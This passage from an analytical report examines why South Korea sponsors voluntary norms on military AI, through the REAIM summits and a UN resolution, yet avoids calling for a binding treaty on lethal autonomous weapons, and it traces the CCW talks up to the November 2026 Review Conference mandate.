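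Critics reply that consensus also lets those powers block an agreement. Human Rights Watch wrote in December 2024 that a handful of them, "notably India, Israel, Russia, and the United States", had repeatedly blocked proposals to negotiate a binding instrument. It argued that the Assembly would also allow more discussion of ethics, human rights law, proliferation and the risk of an arms race.

The claim about universal acceptance also has a membership problem. The 21 states pointed out that countries outside the CCW may attend the GGE as observers but have no part in its decisions. North Korea is outside the convention, so a protocol would not bind it even if every CCW party joined. Moving the talks to New York would not solve this, because North Korea could also refuse to join a treaty made there. It voted against the LAWS texts of 2024 and 2026.

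The General Assembly can adopt a treaty by majority vote when consensus fails, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty at its negotiating conference in 2013, and the Assembly adopted it a few days later. Ten years later, at the First Committee meeting that took up the first LAWS draft, Cuba was still complaining that the treaty had been put to "a premature vote". South Korea joined the treaty and voted at that meeting for a draft resolution supporting it, so it does not object to every treaty made without consensus. But the example also supports the case for negotiating in Geneva, because Russia never signed the treaty and the United States signed but did not ratify it.

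Either side can also cite the elements that the GGE adopted in September 2026. Russia and the United States accepted them, which a majority vote in the General Assembly could not have guaranteed. But they did so only after the group dropped provisions that many other states wanted.

A state can prefer Geneva and still want to negotiate a treaty there, within the CCW. In September 2025, 42 states told the GGE in Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Nine of them, including France, Germany and Italy, were among the 21 countries that had argued in New York that May for the GGE as the forum. South Korea had made the same argument then, but it did not sign the statement.

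## Why does South Korea sponsor norms on military AI but hold back from a treaty on autonomous weapons?

The norms that South Korea sponsors are voluntary, and the UN resolution it leads on military AI leaves autonomous weapons to the talks in Geneva. It can therefore support both without committing itself to a treaty on autonomous weapons. South Korea is not known to have rejected such a treaty, but it has avoided calling for negotiations on one. It says that rules must balance security with humanitarian concerns and that the major powers must take part. The threat from North Korea is another plausible reason, although South Korea did not mention it when it discussed the future of the talks in November 2025 and September 2026.

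### Three summits and a resolution

The first REAIM summit, held in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a "Call to Action" inviting governments to develop national strategies and principles for the responsible military use of AI. About 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States and China.

South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in September 2024. In his closing remarks, Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul presented its "Blueprint for Action" as the "collective answer" to the earlier call (Cho, 2024). More than 60 countries supported the Blueprint, but China did not. The Blueprint is more specific than the Call to Action. Under it, military uses of AI should comply with international law, people remain responsible for them, and humans keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

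The third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, produced "Pathways to Action", which covers human responsibility, chains of command, testing and training. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, including South Korea but not the United States or China.

Because these documents are voluntary, a government that endorsed the Blueprint and then ignored it would break a political promise but no law.

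South Korea and the Netherlands have also led a yearly General Assembly resolution on military AI since 2024. The first version affirmed that international law applies, called for narrowing the AI gap between rich and poor countries, and requested a report on states' views, according to the South Korean foreign ministry's *ROK-led Resolution on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain Adopted* (2024). The ministry called it the first UN resolution on military AI, and only the third First Committee resolution South Korea had led since joining the UN in 1991. It presented the result as evidence of South Korea's growing leadership in disarmament diplomacy, which gives the government a reason to sponsor norms whatever its view of a treaty.

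On 30 October 2026, 171 states voted in the First Committee for the third version of the Seoul-led resolution on military AI. This version added a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, as Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. The draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons had received 163 votes the day before.

### Autonomous weapons on a separate track

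The 2024 resolution asked for views on military AI "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". South Korea repeated this phrase in the title of its 2025 submission, which is mostly about intelligence, surveillance and software that helps commanders make decisions. South Korea argued that such systems could help soldiers tell combatants from civilians, but warned that people might trust them too readily. It also described a pilot project to use AI to help run its peacekeepers' camp in South Sudan.

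Leaving out LAWS avoids duplicating the work of the GGE. It also lets governments that disagree about a LAWS treaty vote for the same resolution. But some systems can fall on either side of the boundary, depending on how an army uses them. The resolution covers software that recommends targets to an officer. If the army lets the software fire without the officer's approval, the weapon it controls becomes a LAWS.

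South Korea has used broader language when discussing voluntary norms on military AI than when discussing lethal autonomous weapons. Its 2025 submission calls for "appropriate human involvement" and includes human rights law among the rules that apply. In the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, however, South Korea was open to a narrower reference to the law of armed conflict.

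The submission also contains South Korea's clearest known objection to binding rules. South Korea wrote that establishing "legally binding instruments or norms" would be "premature" before states share an understanding of responsible military AI. This does not show its view on a LAWS treaty, because South Korea set LAWS aside at the start of the submission. The argument would also be weaker for LAWS, which states have discussed for more than a decade and which have an agreed working characterisation.

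### How far does the reluctance go?

South Korea has mostly declined to prejudge the outcome on LAWS. In November 2025, it warned against "hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion". This may have been a reply to the 42 states, not including South Korea, that had said two months earlier that they were ready to negotiate. A 44-state version of their statement went to the same CCW meeting as South Korea's paper. But "one-sided" could describe any outcome that left a large group of states dissatisfied.

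By 4 September 2026, Automated Decision Research counted 76 states that had said they were ready to negotiate, including observers outside the CCW. It is unconfirmed whether South Korea was among them. Joining them would not have required it to support a treaty, since they called for negotiations on "an instrument" and some had not explicitly backed a legally binding one. In total, 130 states had at some point expressed general support for a binding instrument.

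When the CCW's parties met on 7 and 8 September to prepare for the Review Conference, South Korea had a good opportunity to clarify its view. On the first day, its ambassador called the GGE's agreed elements "a remarkable milestone", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, and promised a more detailed statement about the next mandate. In that statement, South Korea asked for a "mutually acceptable outcome on the modalities for future discussions", according to the United Nations' transcript, but neither requested negotiations nor objected to them.

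Other delegations were more direct. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and said that "another deliberative mandate" would not settle the remaining issues. France said the mandate could be for negotiations, but that France would work towards whatever could win consensus. Japan's position was perhaps the closest to South Korea's, but unlike South Korea, it named rules as the goal. It wanted to continue "substantive discussions" in the CCW and work towards rules that could command consensus.

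South Korea has also been less explicit about a treaty than Australia, its partner in the 2023 draft articles. In 2024 Australia wanted states to build a shared understanding of existing law "before pursuing any new legal instrument", according to Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). Canada, another partner, accepted that a treaty was one option but found it unclear what gap in the law a treaty would fill.

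There is some evidence that South Korea does not object to binding weapons rules in principle. The 2023 draft articles could become either a protocol or a voluntary text. South Korea also supported a new CCW protocol on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, until that effort failed in 2011. The source for this is an earlier edition of The Monitor's *Korea, Republic of*, a country profile by researchers who track compliance with the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. The proposed protocol was weaker than the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which other states had negotiated outside the CCW and which South Korea has not joined. If South Korea has a similar preference on LAWS, it could accept a modest protocol that includes the major powers, but not a strict treaty without them.

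### The reasons South Korea gives

South Korea presents the CCW as a way of "balancing security and humanitarian concerns". It used almost the same words in its 2024 and 2025 papers and in its ambassador's September 2026 speech. In its 2024 submission on LAWS, it called the security side "military necessity". A state that expects to need autonomous weapons for its defence will want rules that permit them, but a treaty could also permit weapons that meet certain conditions, as the two-tier approach would.

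South Korea's emphasis on existing law also only partly explains its reluctance. A treaty that added little to IHL might seem unnecessary, but accepting it would require few changes. The reluctance is easier to understand if South Korea expects negotiations to produce stricter rules than it has proposed, such as a requirement for human control over each attack.

The third reason is that South Korea wants the major powers to take part. On 8 September it stressed "the importance of bringing all major states into the process" so that the work would be practical, effective and unified. A treaty without Russia or the United States would not limit two of the largest military powers, and could leave South Korea bound by rules that its ally and some of its likely opponents had refused. But France, Germany and Italy also prefer to work with the major powers in the CCW, and they still signed the 42-state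 statement. South Korea's preference for consensus therefore helps explain why it chose Geneva, but is a weaker explanation for its silence about negotiating there.

South Korea does not apply the same condition to REAIM. It endorsed the 2026 document even though the United States and China did not. This may be because REAIM's principles, unlike a treaty, are not legally binding, so a country can stop following them if a rival gains an advantage by ignoring them.

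### North Korea, the alliance, recruits and exports

South Korea has given a more specific security reason for its position on cluster munitions. Since 2015, it has abstained on the yearly General Assembly resolution promoting the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Each year it has cited the "unique security situation on the Korean Peninsula" as its main reason, according to The Monitor's *Korea, Republic of*, which covers events up to December 2021.

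The same reasoning could apply to LAWS. North Korea has artillery and missiles within range of Seoul, and a defender facing a large salvo might have seconds to respond. A new CCW protocol would also restrict the South without restricting the North. But the cluster munitions convention bans an entire type of weapon that South Korea wanted to keep, while a two-tier treaty on LAWS would probably still allow missile interceptors and might even allow an armed border system under limits.

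The alliance with the United States is another possible explanation. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea, and the two armies plan to fight together, so a treaty that bound only one of the two countries could complicate joint operations. South Korea helped the United States write the 2023 draft articles and took similar positions at the GGE's last session. But Germany and Italy also host American troops, and both signed the 42-state statement. South Korea also did not join the United States in voting against the October 2026 resolution. The alliance may make South Korea more cautious, but it does not determine South Korea's position.

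South Korea's low birth rate is reducing the number of young men available for conscription, and autonomous systems could replace some of the soldiers who watch the border or crew vehicles. The defence ministry has been preparing to use more AI. According to the submission on military AI, it created a data policy division in 2022, a high-level committee on data and AI in 2024 and an AI policy team in 2025. The creation of these bodies does not show that the ministry plans to field weapons that fire without approval. A shortage of soldiers would explain an interest in autonomy, but a LAWS treaty would not cover many of its uses, such as unarmed surveillance or driverless supply vehicles.

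South Korea is also a growing arms exporter, with large sales of tanks and artillery to Poland. The closest it comes to an industrial argument is a warning in its submission on military AI that "overly risk-centric or restrictive" discussions could stifle innovation, but that again concerned AI outside LAWS. France, Germany and Italy also have large arms industries and are ready to negotiate, so arms exports do not distinguish South Korea from them.

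Of these four explanations, the threat from North Korea best distinguishes South Korea from the European allies. Several other states with a hostile neighbour have also been cautious. Poland, Ukraine and the three Baltic states all abstained on the 2024 LAWS resolution. Australia does not fit this pattern, because it faces no comparable threat on its border but has opposed a treaty more openly than South Korea has.

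### The Dutch comparison

The Netherlands started REAIM with South Korea and leads the same resolution on military AI, yet it favours a binding CCW protocol on LAWS. Sponsoring voluntary norms therefore does not by itself explain South Korea's reluctance to support a treaty.

South Korea and the Netherlands largely agree on the military value of autonomous technology. *UNGA 1C80*, the Netherlands' 2025 statement to the First Committee, recognised the "military necessity of autonomous capabilities". It also said that states need clear measures where existing law "does not suffice", and that these would give industry a framework for responsible innovation. South Korea more often presents restrictive rules as a possible obstacle to innovation.

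Comparing South Korea with the Netherlands cannot show why the two governments reached different conclusions. Both are American allies with defence industries, which counts against explanations based only on the alliance or exports. But the Netherlands shares no border with an enemy, and it belongs to NATO, whose many members would share the burden of its defence. It also chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026, which gave it an unusual interest in the group's success.

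### Do voluntary norms delay a treaty?

Some treaty supporters worry that voluntary norms let governments appear to act on autonomous weapons while avoiding legal limits. A minister can host a summit, endorse principles and then argue that states should see how the principles work before writing a treaty. Each new process also takes up some of diplomats' limited time.

In its 2025 submission, South Korea called REAIM, the GGE and an American-led political declaration on military AI "mutually reinforcing and complementary". There is a reasonable case for this. An army that has learned to test AI systems and record who approved them would find it easier to comply with a later treaty. Officials from countries with little expertise can also learn about the subject at a REAIM meeting before they negotiate in Geneva.

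The Dutch example supports South Korea to some extent, since the Netherlands worked on REAIM while chairing the talks that produced the GGE's elements, but it does not show that every sponsor will move on to binding rules. The worry about delay applies more to some proposals made within the CCW. At the September 2026 preparatory meeting, India wanted the GGE to become a place where states compare how they implement the agreed elements, and the United States proposed voluntary exchanges about national practice. Such exchanges could inform a treaty or occupy the group for years without one. South Korea has long supported exchanges of this kind but has not said whether they should lead to binding rules.

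### The Review Conference of November 2026

By the time the Review Conference opened on 16 November, governments had proposed very different mandates for the next stage:

- Austria, Brazil and the Philippines wanted negotiations on a binding instrument. Switzerland shared that aim but was open to combining binding and voluntary parts.
- The United States wanted several more years of work, with more meetings and expert subgroups, to clarify how existing law applies. It left open what the group should produce.
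- India wanted enough time for further deliberation, and Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion.
- Panama proposed that if the group merely repeated its old mandate, it should meet for no more than five days a year instead of ten.

The chair of the committee on lethal autonomous weapons, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed concluding treaty talks by 2028. Russia had blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference. The conference then ran past its scheduled end because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, as Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. On the morning of 21 November, the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

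The new mandate gives the experts until 2028 to draft an instrument, whereas the 2023 mandate covered only "elements" of one. But the instrument's legal status is unsettled, and a later CCW meeting would have to adopt it as a protocol by consensus. Løvold therefore describes the result as a failure to start treaty negotiations, while CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) describes it as an agreement watered down by opposition from countries such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

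There is no known public record of what South Korea said or signed at the conference. The parties decided by consensus, so South Korea did not block the outcome, but that does not show which of the rival proposals it preferred. The compromise meets the requests it made in September: the work stays in the CCW, the major powers remain involved, and all parties accepted the mandate. South Korea can also take part in two more years of drafting without saying whether it would accept a binding protocol.
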